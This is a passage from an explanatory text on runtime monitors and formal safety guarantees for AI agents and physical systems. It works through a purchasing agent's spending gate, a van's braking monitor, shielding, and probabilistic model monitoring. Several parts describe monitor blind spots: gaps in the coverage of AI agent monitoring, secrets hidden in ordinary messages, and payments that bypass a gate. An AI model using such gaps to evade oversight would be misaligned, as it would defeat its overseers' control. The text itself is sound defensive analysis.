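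C3LLM is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A lower bound of 72% is alarming even if real attackers behave somewhat differently from the sampled ones, but a low upper bound is reassuring only to the extent that real attackers resemble them. The adaptive distribution imitates an attacker who responds to refusals, but only by choosing among 100 prepared questions. Wang and colleagues think that, for any language model, a large enough space of conversations contains one that produces a catastrophic answer. An attacker who searches for that conversation is not sampling from any of their distributions.

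## How is a guarantee stated when a runtime monitor is part of it?

Some assumptions cannot be proved before deployment but are easy to check during it. For example, nobody can prove in January how much the purchasing agent will have spent by noon on a given day in June, but a program can get the figure from the bank at that time. A guarantee that relies on such checks has to state what a passed check establishes, how long the result remains valid, and what happens when a check fails.

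### A simple controller behind a complex one

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one while gaining the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). A complex, unverified controller normally runs the system. When a monitor detects a problem, a simple, verified fallback controller takes over.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. In the example, engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a small verified component that stops it from adding, deleting or changing items. A checker then tests whether the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The output is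 always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

In a physical system, the monitor often can't tell whether a command is correct. Sha points out that it only has to check whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the command, and reject the command if not. The Boeing 777, for example, normally flies on sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and has a second controller that uses the older and simpler control laws of the 747. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the second controller can handle.

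The unverified controller can also be a human. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in 2016. As the aircraft dived, its automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part runs on time and works despite every fault they have decided to allow for. The purchasing agent's gate is a small example of this design, and its fallback is not to pay.

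### Shielding a learning agent

Shielding applies the same idea to an agent that learns by trial and error, and protects it both during and after training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a filter, called a shield, in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. The firm's gate works the second way. If it worked the first way, it would show the learned model how much it could still spend that day.

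The computation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the agent has some strategy that avoids every forbidden state from then on, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in safe states.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. Suppose the car moves along a row of squares. On each turn it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves forward a number of squares equal to its new speed. At speed 3 with two squares left, the car is still on the row but can no longer stop in time. The best it can do is slow to 2, which takes it to the last square, and on the next turn it can only slow to 1, which takes it over the edge.

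An algorithm finds these states by working backwards. It first removes every state from which all actions lead immediately over the edge, such as speed 2 on the last square. Then it removes every state from which all actions lead over the edge or to a removed state, such as speed 3 with two squares left. It repeats this second step until no more states can be removed. Speed 3 with three squares left remains, because the car can slow to 2, then 1, then 0.

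The result applies to the real environment only if the simplified model allows everything that environment can do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model automatically for small grid worlds, in which an agent crosses slippery ground near lava or avoids a pursuer. This works because the environment is itself a program. For a real street, someone has to write the model and justify it.

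### How far ahead a monitor has to look

Suppose a learned model drives the firm's delivery van, which is heading towards a wall at 20 metres per second. The specification is that the van never reaches the wall. The van can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s². Every 0.5 seconds, a monitor reads the distance and speed and lets the learned model continue until the next check or applies the brakes.

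A monitor that only checked whether the van had reached the wall would always be too late. From 20 m/s, the van needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, but a limit of 40 metres is also too low. If the monitor lets the van continue, it can't intervene for another half second, and in the worst case the learned model accelerates as hard as it can. The van then travels

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres

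and reaches 21 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 metres. The van may therefore continue only if it has at least 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres free, or about 54.4.

In general, for speed *v*, maximum acceleration *A*, braking *B* and time between checks ε, the required distance is

*v*ε + ½*A*ε² + (*v* + *A*ε)² / (2*B*).

The safety proof is by induction. The invariant is that the van can stop within the remaining distance *d*, that is, *v*² / (2*B*) ≤ *d*. If a check passes, the calculation above shows that the invariant will still hold at the next check. If a check fails, the van brakes. Each metre it travels while braking reduces both *d* and its stopping distance by a metre, so the invariant holds until it stops.

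Suppose the road is wet and the van can brake at only 4 m/s². Stopping from 21 m/s takes 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.125 metres, so the van needs about 65.4 metres, including the 10.25 it travels before the next check. The monitor still uses the dry-road figure, so with 60 metres free it approves another half second, and the learned model accelerates. At the next check the van is 49.75 metres from the wall and moving at 21 m/s. The monitor applies the brakes, but the van hits the wall at about 6.6 m/s. The software did what the proof describes, and on a dry road the same actions would have stopped the van with more than 5 metres to spare.

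A guarantee with a monitor therefore has to answer several questions, most of which change the required distance:

- **What does the monitor observe?** If the distance reading can be 1 metre too high and the speed reading 0.5 m/s too low, the van needs a reading of at least 57.7 metres.
- **How often does it check?** With a check every 0.1 seconds, 42.8 metres is enough. If the computer is busy and skips a check, the 54.4 figure no longer holds.
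- **What can change between checks?** The calculation allows for acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and a wall that stays still. A steep hill or a car pulling out could break either assumption.
- **How long does a response take?** If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, the van could accelerate for 0.8 seconds in total, and needs 63.3 metres.
- **Which effects does it cover?** This guarantee covers a collision with the wall in front. It doesn't cover a car behind that fails to stop in time.
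- **From which states is the fallback safe?** Braking works only if the invariant already holds. No monitor can help if someone switches it on when the van is 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s.

A learned model's mistakes are harder for a monitor to observe than distance and speed. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, note that a monitor usually can't measure directly whether a neural network's answer is right, because nobody has labelled the new input. It has to use a surrogate, such as whether the input resembles the training data. They add that monitors are also software and need testing themselves.

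### What a passed check proves

Mistakes are easy to make when deriving a monitor by hand. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a theorem prover to derive monitors from a proved model and to prove the monitors correct. They did this for models of cruise control, European train control and a ground robot.

Let φ describe the permitted starting states and ψ the safe states. The model α describes one cycle, in which the controller makes a decision and the physical system then moves for a short time. The method starts with a proof, made in advance, that every run of the model from a state satisfying φ ends in a state satisfying ψ, after any number of cycles.

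During operation, the monitor compares each reading with the previous one and checks whether the model could have gone from one to the other. If the van was 100 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, half a second later it could be 89.75 metres away at 21 m/s. It could not be 85 metres away, because no permitted acceleration would take it that far. The theorem is then:

If the first state satisfies φ, and every pair of consecutive readings so far passes the monitor, then the current state satisfies ψ.

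Each pair has a run of the model that explains it, and the proof joins these runs end to end. The result is also a run of the model, because the model may repeat its cycle any number of times. This run starts in φ, so by the earlier proof it ends in ψ.

When the monitor's checks pass, the proof about the model also applies to that run of the real system, and no one has to show that the model is right in general. But the conclusion covers only the state at the latest reading, not what happened between readings or what will happen next. The readings also have to be accurate, or the model has to allow for their errors. If a check fails, the system may still be safe, but the proof no longer applies to it.

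The wet road shows why the wording matters. The van's readings were 60 metres at 20 m/s and then 49.75 metres at 21 m/s. Both fit the model exactly because the van accelerated as it would on a dry road, so the monitor passed. The theorem's conclusion was also true, since the van had not hit the wall, but a crash was already unavoidable. The readings first departed from the model half a second later, when the brakes had slowed the van to 19 m/s instead of 18.5.

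Mitsch and Platzer therefore add two other monitors. A controller monitor checks each decision before it reaches the motor or brakes, as the 54.4-metre test does. If the current state satisfies the invariant and the decision passes, the invariant still holds after the decision. A prediction monitor also allows for some difference between the model and reality, approving a decision only if no deviation up to a stated size could break the invariant before the next check. This assumes that the real deviation stays within that size and that the next check comes on time. They point out that no guarantee is possible without some such bound.

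A prediction monitor would not have saved the van if the monitor's invariant still assumed braking at 5 m/s². With 60 metres free, the van would satisfy that invariant half a second later, even though it couldn't stop in time on a wet road. The engineers would have to put the weaker braking into the model and prove the model safe again, which gives the 65.4-metre figure.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove when a fallback can recover from a failed check. If the controller makes a bad decision, the monitor can discard it before it takes effect and use the fallback's decision instead. The invariant then still holds, provided the physical system follows the model. If the physical system deviates from the model, the monitor can detect this only from the effects. Mitsch and Platzer note that "there is no way of reverting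 time", so the fallback can no longer act when the deviation began, as it would have needed to.

Engineers also have to prevent needless alarms. No real van matches an exact model perfectly, so a monitor based on such a model would trigger the fallback constantly. The model needs to include the normal range of sensor error and disturbance. The monitor's arithmetic also involves rounding, so Mitsch and Platzer calculate with intervals that contain the exact values. Rounding can then cause an unnecessary alarm but not a wrong approval.

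*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends this approach to the executable program and tests it on an ordinary robot. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment behaves as modelled, which verified monitors check while the robot runs.

### When the fallback fails too

On the wet road, the monitor and the fallback both relied on braking at 5 m/s². When that assumption failed, the monitor approved an unsafe step and the fallback was too weak to correct it. A fallback protects the van only if it still works when the assumption that triggered it is false. The van's engineers could plan for the worst grip they expect, but this soon becomes impractical. On ice that allows braking at only 1 m/s², the van would need about 231 metres to stop.

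The F-16's designers faced a similar problem, because the automatic recovery manoeuvre relies on the navigation system to tell which way is up. If that system failed, the aircraft could roll upside down and pull towards the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that the requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. This avoids a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection.

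Stopping may also be unsafe. A van can usually stop safely, but not on a railway crossing. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so its fallback may be to circle in an area clear of obstacles. Halting a program halfway through a database change can leave the data in a worse state than either finishing or never starting. If the purchasing agent ordered medicines for a clinic, refusing a payment might do more harm than exceeding the budget. Engineers have to show that the system can reach a safe condition and remain there, and the fallback may need to do much more than stop the system.

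One response is to check the backup controller's plan continually during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that these checks can replace an advance proof that the controller is safe. As Hobbs and colleagues describe the general approach, the system simulates the backup plan from its current state, and if a new plan fails the check, it can revert to the last one that passed. This allows more powerful backup controllers, but the simulation still depends on a model of the system.

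Large safety margins can also undermine a guarantee, because people may switch off a monitor that intervenes unnecessarily, and the guarantee does not hold while the monitor is off. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. The developers had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt uncomfortable. From the results, they decided that a recovery should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

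### What halting cannot achieve

Many software monitors can do only one thing about a violation, which is to halt the program. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce. The monitor sees one run, step by step, and can't see the future or other runs that might have happened. It follows that:

- the policy must judge each run on its own;
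- if the policy rejects the beginning of a run, it must also reject every continuation, because the monitor can't wait to see whether things improve;
- if the policy rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have a moment at which to halt.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens, such as "The day's total never exceeds 1,000 pounds." "Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because however long an invoice has been waiting, the agent might still pay it. The monitor can therefore never detect a violation, and halting the agent would only prevent it from paying.

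Schneider gives the example of a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the seller can satisfy it by taking the money and doing nothing. A monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce the stronger rule that payment guarantees service.

A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the owner requires the agent to pay every invoice within 30 days. This is a safety property, because if an invoice is still unpaid on day 31, the violation is definite. Halting the agent can't prevent that violation, since the deadline still passes. A monitor that can also act could pay the invoice itself on day 29, but the guarantee would then have to assume that the account has enough money and that the bank's connection works.

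The condition that each run be judged on its own excludes secrecy. The agent's emails reveal the payroll if they would have been different with a different payroll, and one run can't show that. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as sending no messages after reading the payroll file, which prevents that kind of leak but also blocks harmless messages.

Besides complete mediation and protection from tampering, a monitor needs enough control over the system to halt it. A van's monitor, for example, could halt the driving program without stopping the van.

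### A written guarantee for the purchasing agent

The original proof of the 1,000-pound limit assumed that the ledger was always current, and two simultaneous orders broke that assumption. A monitor can replace it with weaker assumptions. Suppose the firm makes three changes:

- Every five minutes, a monitor reads the day's total from the bank. If it is at most 900 pounds, the monitor gives the gate a permit that expires six minutes after the reading.
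- The gate pays nothing without a valid permit.
- The gate handles one request at a time and releases at most 100 pounds in any ten minutes. It counts these payments in its own memory, and after a restart it waits ten minutes before paying anything.

The guarantee could then read:

> **Spending guarantee, version 3.** If the assumptions below hold, at most 1,000 pounds leaves the supplies account on any calendar day, whatever the learned model requests. If a check fails or does not happen, the gate stops paying when the current permit expires and stays stopped until the office manager restarts it. The guarantee does not cover whether invoices are paid, prices are fair or suppliers are honest. It expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if any listed component changes.

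| Statement | Status | Scope and version |
|---|---|---|
| The gate follows the permit, ten-minute and restart rules | Proved | Source code of gate 2.3, for any learned model |
| The monitor issues permits only as described | Proved | Source code of monitor 1.4 |
| The bank's total for the day is at most 900 pounds | Monitored | Every five minutes, through bank interface 4 |
| The installed gate is version 2.3 | Monitored | File comparison before each permit; does not detect faults in memory |
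| The proof checker, compiler, operating system and hardware work correctly | Assumed | Proof checker 4.2, compiler 5.1, server image 12 |
| Every payment from the account passes through the gate | Assumed | Supplies account only, with no cards or direct debits |
| The bank's total includes each payment within two minutes of its release | Assumed | Bank interface 4 |
| Nobody resets the server's clock while the gate is running | Assumed | Server image 12 |
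| The limit is what the owner wants | Assumed; not needed for the proof | Specification 3, signed by the owner |

When the gate releases a payment, its permit comes from a reading at most six minutes old, which showed a total of at most 900 pounds. The reading could have missed payments from the two minutes before it. The gate therefore released any payments missing from that total within the last eight minutes. These can't come to more than 100 pounds, so the day's total is at most 1,000 pounds.

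The ledger is no longer on the list. The gate can still check it, with a limit of 900 pounds, so that the monitor rarely has to intervene, but an out-of-date ledger can't break the guarantee. If the orders for paper and toner arrived together again, the gate would block the second because 80 + 70 is more than 100. But the agent can no longer place an order above 100 pounds.

The fallback works even when the connection fails. If the bank stops responding or the monitor crashes, the permit runs out and the gate stops by itself. A design in which the monitor had to send a "stop" message would fail if the monitor crashed. The gate uses the same clock for the permit and the ten-minute limit, so a clock fault could affect both, and the clock belongs on the list. Judging how likely any of the assumed lines is to be false takes separate evidence, which the table doesn't provide.

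The version numbers are there because a guarantee applies to one combination of software, assumptions and specification. Gopinath argues that changing any of these requires installing the matching checks, and that a new limit can't erase an earlier violation. If the firm lowers the daily limit to 500 pounds and updates the gate's ledger check but leaves the monitor's threshold at 900, the system will appear to work until the ledger falls behind. The agent could then spend 1,000 pounds.

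## Can a monitor tell that an assumption no longer holds?

The monitor in the firm's written guarantee checks the system's behaviour by testing whether the day's total is at most 900 pounds. Nothing checks the guarantee's assumption that the bank's total includes each payment within two minutes of its release. If the bank's reporting slowed to ten minutes, every reading might still be within the limit, but the proof would no longer apply.

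A monitor for this assumption would record when the gate releases each payment and when the payment first appears in the bank's total. It could raise an alarm even on a day when the agent had spent only 50 pounds. Monitoring the spending can also reveal a false assumption, but later and less precisely. If the proof is valid and the total reaches 1,050 pounds, at least one assumption must have been false, but the firm still has to find out which.

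*Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains that assumptions about the environment can't be checked until deployment, because nobody can confirm them before the environment is fixed. It also calls for engineers to verify the monitor. A program usually receives its data through an input library that may change the format, so engineers have to prove that an alarm corresponds to a real violation.

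Many existing monitors detect unusual inputs but have no link to a guarantee. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that sees an odd-looking stop sign, where it is unclear how far the sign's appearance undermines a proof that the car won't collide. The paper's method starts from a logical formula that states which assumptions are sufficient for safety. A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and a function combines the estimates. If the drone's wind assumption holds with probability 0.95 and its battery assumption with probability 0.9, and the two are independent, both hold with probability 0.855. Gopinath cautions that even a well-calibrated estimate doesn't establish a guarantee that is supposed to hold in every case.

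### Established, violated or unknown

Gopinath argues that a monitor of assumptions needs three possible results: established, violated and unknown. "Unknown" applies when evidence is missing, out of date, ambiguous or of uncertain origin. If the bank last responded twenty minutes ago, the firm has no evidence that the bank's reporting is slow and no current evidence that it is prompt.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, derives the same three answers from what an observer can know. The monitor returns "true" if the property holds in every run of the system that fits the observations so far, "false" if it holds in none of them, and "unknown" otherwise.

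Suppose the assumption is that the wind on a route never exceeds 5 metres per second. A single accurate reading of 6 refutes it, but no number of calm readings can establish it, because the next flight might be windy. It is easier to establish that the wind will stay within the limit for one ten-minute flight. A current reading of 2 metres per second is enough if the wind can't rise by more than 3 in that time, but the firm then needs a reason to believe the wind can't rise faster.

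A monitor that only raises alarms doesn't distinguish an assumption that has been established from one whose status is unknown. For example, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor that outputs 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, so a 0 doesn't establish that the assumption holds. Gopinath makes the general point that detecting no violations proves nothing unless someone has shown that the monitor is complete, meaning that it would have detected any violation.

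Suppose a monitor compares the gate's records with the supplies account to find payments that bypassed the gate. It can't detect payments by company card, which come from a different account, so it would raise no alert whether or not the agent had the card. METR reported similar gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), and OpenAI has since closed some of them.

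In *From Specs to Apps*, Said, Naska and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to check whether Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web follow formal models for which they had proved security properties, such as the secrecy of the first key in a conversation. The monitor detected faults they introduced on purpose, including malformed messages. But it receives only the events that specially added code reports, so it can't detect a leak through memory or timing. A malicious app could also write a secret key into an ordinary chat message, and the monitor could not distinguish the key from other text. The firm would have the same problem if its purchasing agent hid payroll figures in an email to a supplier.

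### Measuring how well a model fits

Some environment models give probabilities, and one surprising event doesn't refute a probability. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors for such models. It uses "alignment" to mean the fit between an environment model and reality, not whether an AI system does what people want.

At each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state. The monitor observes the next state and scores the prediction. One scoring rule, the Brier score, is the sum of the squared differences between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the state that occurred, 0 for the others), so a lower score means a better prediction.

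Suppose the drone's model gives a 1% chance that the wind will exceed 5 metres per second on a flight, but the true chance is 3%. The model's Brier score is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002 for a calm flight and 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.9602 for a windy one. Its long-run average is about 0.0590, while a model with the correct 3% would average 0.0582. The Brier score is "proper", meaning no prediction has a lower average score than the true probabilities.

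The monitor puts an interval around the average score so far. An ordinary 95% interval is designed for one look at the data, so a firm that recalculated it after every flight would almost certainly get a wrong one eventually. Henzinger and colleagues instead use a confidence sequence, which gives one interval for each step. There is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals are right, however long the monitor runs. The method requires the monitor to observe the system's full state. It also measures only the model's average fit so far, which would still be good if the model had fitted well for 10,000 flights and badly for the last 50.

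The score is also hard to interpret alone. A perfect model of a fair coin has a Brier score of 0.5, much worse than the score of the drone's faulty wind model, because nobody can predict a coin toss. The differential version of the monitor therefore compares the model with a reference model on the same observations. It gives a result when the interval for the difference between their scores no longer includes zero.

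Henzinger and colleagues tested this on eight systems from the PRISM benchmark suite, a standard collection of probabilistic models. They spoiled each model either by adding a little noise to its probabilities or by inverting them so that likely events became unlikely. They then compared each spoiled model with four references, which ranged from random guessing to the true probabilities. The inverted models lost every comparison, after an average of 29 to 78 observations. Verdicts on the noisy models took between 63 and 562 observations, and four of the 64 comparisons were still undecided after 1,000. Three of those four used the true probabilities as the reference, so for three of the eight systems, the monitor could not tell within 1,000 observations that a slightly wrong model was worse than the truth. A firm can't make that comparison because it doesn't know the true probabilities, and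 beating random guessing is little evidence that a proof still applies.

A model can also be wrong in ways that don't affect the guarantee. In one example, a lender wants to know how much its chance of granting a loan differs between two groups. The model is wrong about how many applicants come from each group but right about each group's chance of getting a loan. The basic monitor reports a mismatch. A weighted version that scores only the lending decisions reports none, which is correct for this purpose. In another example, safety depends on the system never leaving a certain set of states, so the monitor gives departures from that set much more weight and detects the mismatch sooner. Henzinger and colleagues don't yet have a general method for deriving the weights from a specification.

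Giacobbe and colleagues avoid choosing weights by monitoring a condition that the proof itself uses. In their example, a robot moves 0.01 units towards a target or slips back the same distance at each step. The proof that it will arrive requires average progress of at least 0.005 units per step, which the robot achieves if it slips at most a quarter of the time. The monitor tests only whether the robot makes this much progress. If a slope makes the robot slip more often, the condition fails and the proof no longer applies, though the robot may still reach the target.

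### Seven faults before the alarm

Even an ideal monitor takes time to detect a wrong probability. Each windy flight counts as a fault. The model predicts faults in 1% of flights, but the true rate is 3%. Suppose the firm guesses the true rate exactly and uses a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observations are at 3% and at 1%.

The ratio starts at 1. Each fault multiplies it by 0.03 / 0.01 = 3, and each flight without a fault multiplies it by 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98. The firm raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. If the true fault rate is 1% or less, the ratio doesn't rise on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by the same reasoning applied to the gambler's money in the proof about cautious predictors.

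At a true rate of 3%, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per flight. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm comes after roughly 3.0 / 0.0132, or about 230 flights. By then about seven faults have happened. If the drone is flying at the limit of its range, that could mean seven lost drones.

The alarm may come sooner by chance, but not before the third fault, because two faults raise the ratio to at most 9. If the true rate is 2% and the firm tests for that rate, it needs about 770 flights, with 15 faults. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 1,000 at a true rate of 3% takes about 525 flights, with 16 faults. A general-purpose monitor can be much slower. With the Brier score, the average difference between the two wind models is only 0.0008. Henzinger and colleagues' formula implies that their differential monitor would need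 tens of thousands of flights to detect this difference, because its margin of error must allow for the full range of possible scores. Their PRISM results came much sooner because most of those models were wrong about common events.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, show that some monitors can miss a mismatch between a model and reality however long they run. In one of their examples, an agent moves left or right along a line. The model gives each intended move a 75% chance of success, but wind makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%. If the agent goes each way equally often, 25% of moves fail overall, as the model predicts, so a monitor that scores only the predicted probabilities never detects the mismatch.

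A monitor that also uses the agent's position can detect the wind. When the agent went left 90% of the time, such a monitor raised the alarm after about 350 steps, while a score-based monitor took about 1,200. Kurečka and colleagues also tested three monitors on 210,221 simulated runs in which an ideal monitor, given the true probabilities, had raised an alarm. Their general-purpose design missed 5.0% of these, a score-based monitor missed 15.8%, and one that learned every transition separately missed 21.5%.

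All these monitors were designed to limit false alarms, but a monitor that never raises an alarm meets any such limit. Ruchkin and colleagues consider only missed alarms unsafe, so the formal guarantee covers the less dangerous error. Kurečka and colleagues prove that their monitor eventually detects a mismatch almost as fast as the best fixed rule of the type it uses, but this helps only if some rule of that type can detect the mismatch.

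### Assumptions that show in time, too late or never

Bollig distinguishes three kinds of fault: those an observer can recognize within a fixed number of steps, those it will eventually recognize but with no limit on the delay, and those it can never recognize because a faulty run looks the same as a healthy one. A monitor can protect a guarantee only if it recognizes the fault before harm occurs.

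Some assumptions meet this condition, and monitoring works well for them given a suitable check interval and fallback. For example, the firm can compare the installed gate with the verified version before each permit, and the drone can measure the wind during a flight and turn back while it still has enough battery.

For other assumptions, the evidence comes too late. The van's grip on a wet road became apparent only when it braked, and the firm may learn that a supplier is fraudulent only when the goods don't arrive. Gopinath notes that periodic checks can't protect an assumption that may fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action. There are several alternatives:

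- **Collect the evidence where failure is harmless.** The wind test needs about 230 observations of the wind, but the drones don't have to be at the limit of their range. The firm could use a weather station on the route, or make short flights with plenty of spare battery.
- **Assume something weaker.** A van planned for wet-road braking doesn't need to detect rain.
- **Delay the irreversible step.** If the firm pays new suppliers only after delivery, it can discover the fraud before it loses the money.

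A monitor may never observe human motives. Suppose a firm assumes that the manager who approves large orders is honest. A manager who takes bribes might approve the same orders as an honest one for months. For conditions like this, Gopinath recommends explicit outside evidence, conservative bounds or a weaker claim. The firm could audit a sample of orders, or limit how much one person can approve. It could also require a second approval, though it would then have to assume that the two managers don't collude. Or it could make the weaker claim that every large order was approved, whether or not the approval was justified.

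If a monitor's sensors can't detect an event, the system needs a different design or another sensor. The firm could cancel the company card, so there would be no card spending to monitor. It could also have the monitor check card statements, which would reveal the spending, but perhaps a month late. Said and colleagues similarly recommend keeping keys where a malicious app can't read them, because a monitor can't recognize a key hidden in a message.

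### After an update

An update can make an assumption false without changing anything that the assumption mentions. Suppose the firm gives its purchasing agent a tool for scheduling payments, so that the gate can release a payment on Monday and the money leaves on Friday. Nobody has altered the gate, the monitor or the bank connection, but the bank's total no longer includes each payment within two minutes of its release. The agent could spend all week scheduling payments for Friday, and several thousand pounds could leave the account that day.

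Replacing the learned model can also remove the evidence for an assumption, even if the proof holds for any model. The firm's wind records come from routes that the old model chose. If the new model routes flights on a shortcut across a ridge, those records provide little evidence about the winds there, and a monitor that averages over all past flights will be slow to detect the difference. A change of policy can also affect how people behave. If managers have to approve every order above 50 pounds instead of 500, they may get so many requests that they stop reading them.

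Updates can also disconnect the monitor. The WhatsApp Web monitor that Said and colleagues built identifies the functions it watches by their names, so when a new version renames them, someone has to find them again. Until then, the monitor may receive no events and therefore detect no violations, which the firm could mistake for evidence that the new version is working perfectly.

A record of an update to the model, tools or policy identifies the new version but doesn't prove that the guarantee survived the change. The safest response is therefore to mark every assumption as unknown after an update and keep the agent on its fallback until someone has rechecked them all. Gopinath adds that the new set of assumptions must be consistent and that actions already in progress must keep their meaning.

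Good records can shorten this work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a system that links each monitor's output to the claim it supports in an assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. An engineer can then see which claims lose support when an alarm sounds or a component changes. But the links cover only the dependencies that somebody thought of. Before the scheduling tool existed, the firm had no reason to record that its guarantee depended on payments leaving the account the day they were released.

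## How should the ways a guarantee can fail be assessed?

The written guarantee for the purchasing agent has several lines marked "assumed". The firm can't strengthen them all at once, so it has to decide which matter most. A simple bound from probability theory is a good place to start.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose that, if every assumption holds, the agent breaks its limit during the year with probability at most *r*. For an absolute proof *r* is 0, but some guarantees allow a small risk. Let *p*₁ to *pₙ* be the probabilities that each assumption fails at some point in the year. The agent can break its limit only if it does so while every assumption holds, or if at least one assumption fails. Therefore

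probability of a violation ≤ *r* + *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*.

With a proved risk of one in a million and five assumptions that may each fail with probability 1%, the bound is

0.000001 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.050001,

or about 5%. Reducing the proved risk to zero would lower it from 5.0001% to 5%. Halving the chance that just one of the assumptions fails would lower it to 4.5%.

The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one assumption fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If all five always fail together, it is 1%. The true risk may be lower, because the agent may stay within its limit even when an assumption is false. But the bound covers only the assumptions on the list, and all the probabilities have to cover the same period. An assumption that fails with probability 1% each month could contribute up to 12% over a year.

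Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this sum to part of a safety case (an assurance case about safety). That part concerned whether a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument needed all seven of its components to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since the seven doubts can't add up to more than 5%. With illustrative confidences of 60% to 90%, the doubts added up to 150%, so the sum gave no confidence in the conclusion. Multiplying the confidences gave 17%. Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming independence, but only the multiplication needs it.

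Under both methods, a team that looks harder and lists more assumptions gets a worse score than one that stops early, even if its argument is better. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes calculations that depend on how independent and how diverse the parts of an argument are.

### Rating the purchasing agent's assumptions

The firm can assess its guarantee in four steps:

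1. List the assumptions, including those about people and outside organizations.
2. Apply the removal test to each one, and to combinations where one assumption backs up another.
3. Estimate how likely each assumption is to fail during the guarantee's term, and how much harm would follow.
4. Ask whether the failure would be silent and whether anyone could reverse the harm.

An assumption that the proof doesn't need should stay on the list if the owner's real aim depends on it. The table applies the steps to version 3 of the guarantee, for an account that never holds more than 20,000 pounds. The figures are invented for illustration.

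| Assumption | Needed for the proof? | Chance of failing in a year | Loss if it fails | Chance × loss | Silent? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, compiler, operating system and hardware work | Yes | 0.2% | £20,000 | £40 | Until the gate overspends | Partly |
| The file comparison detects any change to the gate | Yes | 0.3% | £20,000 | £60 | Until the gate overspends | Partly |
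| Every payment passes through the gate | Yes | 1.5% | £20,000 | £300 | No, the bank's total shows it | Sometimes |
| The bank's total includes each payment within two minutes | Yes | 2% | £2,000 | £40 | Yes | Mostly, by returning goods |
| Nobody resets the clock | Yes | 1% | £700 | £7 | Yes | Mostly, by returning goods |
| The limit is what the owner wants | No | 5% | £20,000 | £1,000 | Yes | Rarely, if the money went to a fraudster |

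The loss in the bank row follows from the rules in the guarantee. If the bank's reporting slows from two minutes to ten, a reading can miss ten minutes of payments, and the permit lasts up to six minutes after the reading. The gate can release at most 200 pounds in those 16 minutes, so the day's total could reach 1,100 pounds. If the agent overspends by 100 pounds a day for 20 days before anyone notices, the loss is 2,000 pounds. Noticing on the first day would reduce it to 100 pounds, so silent failures deserve extra attention. The clock row assumes that someone sets the clock back an hour, which keeps an old permit valid for an hour too long.

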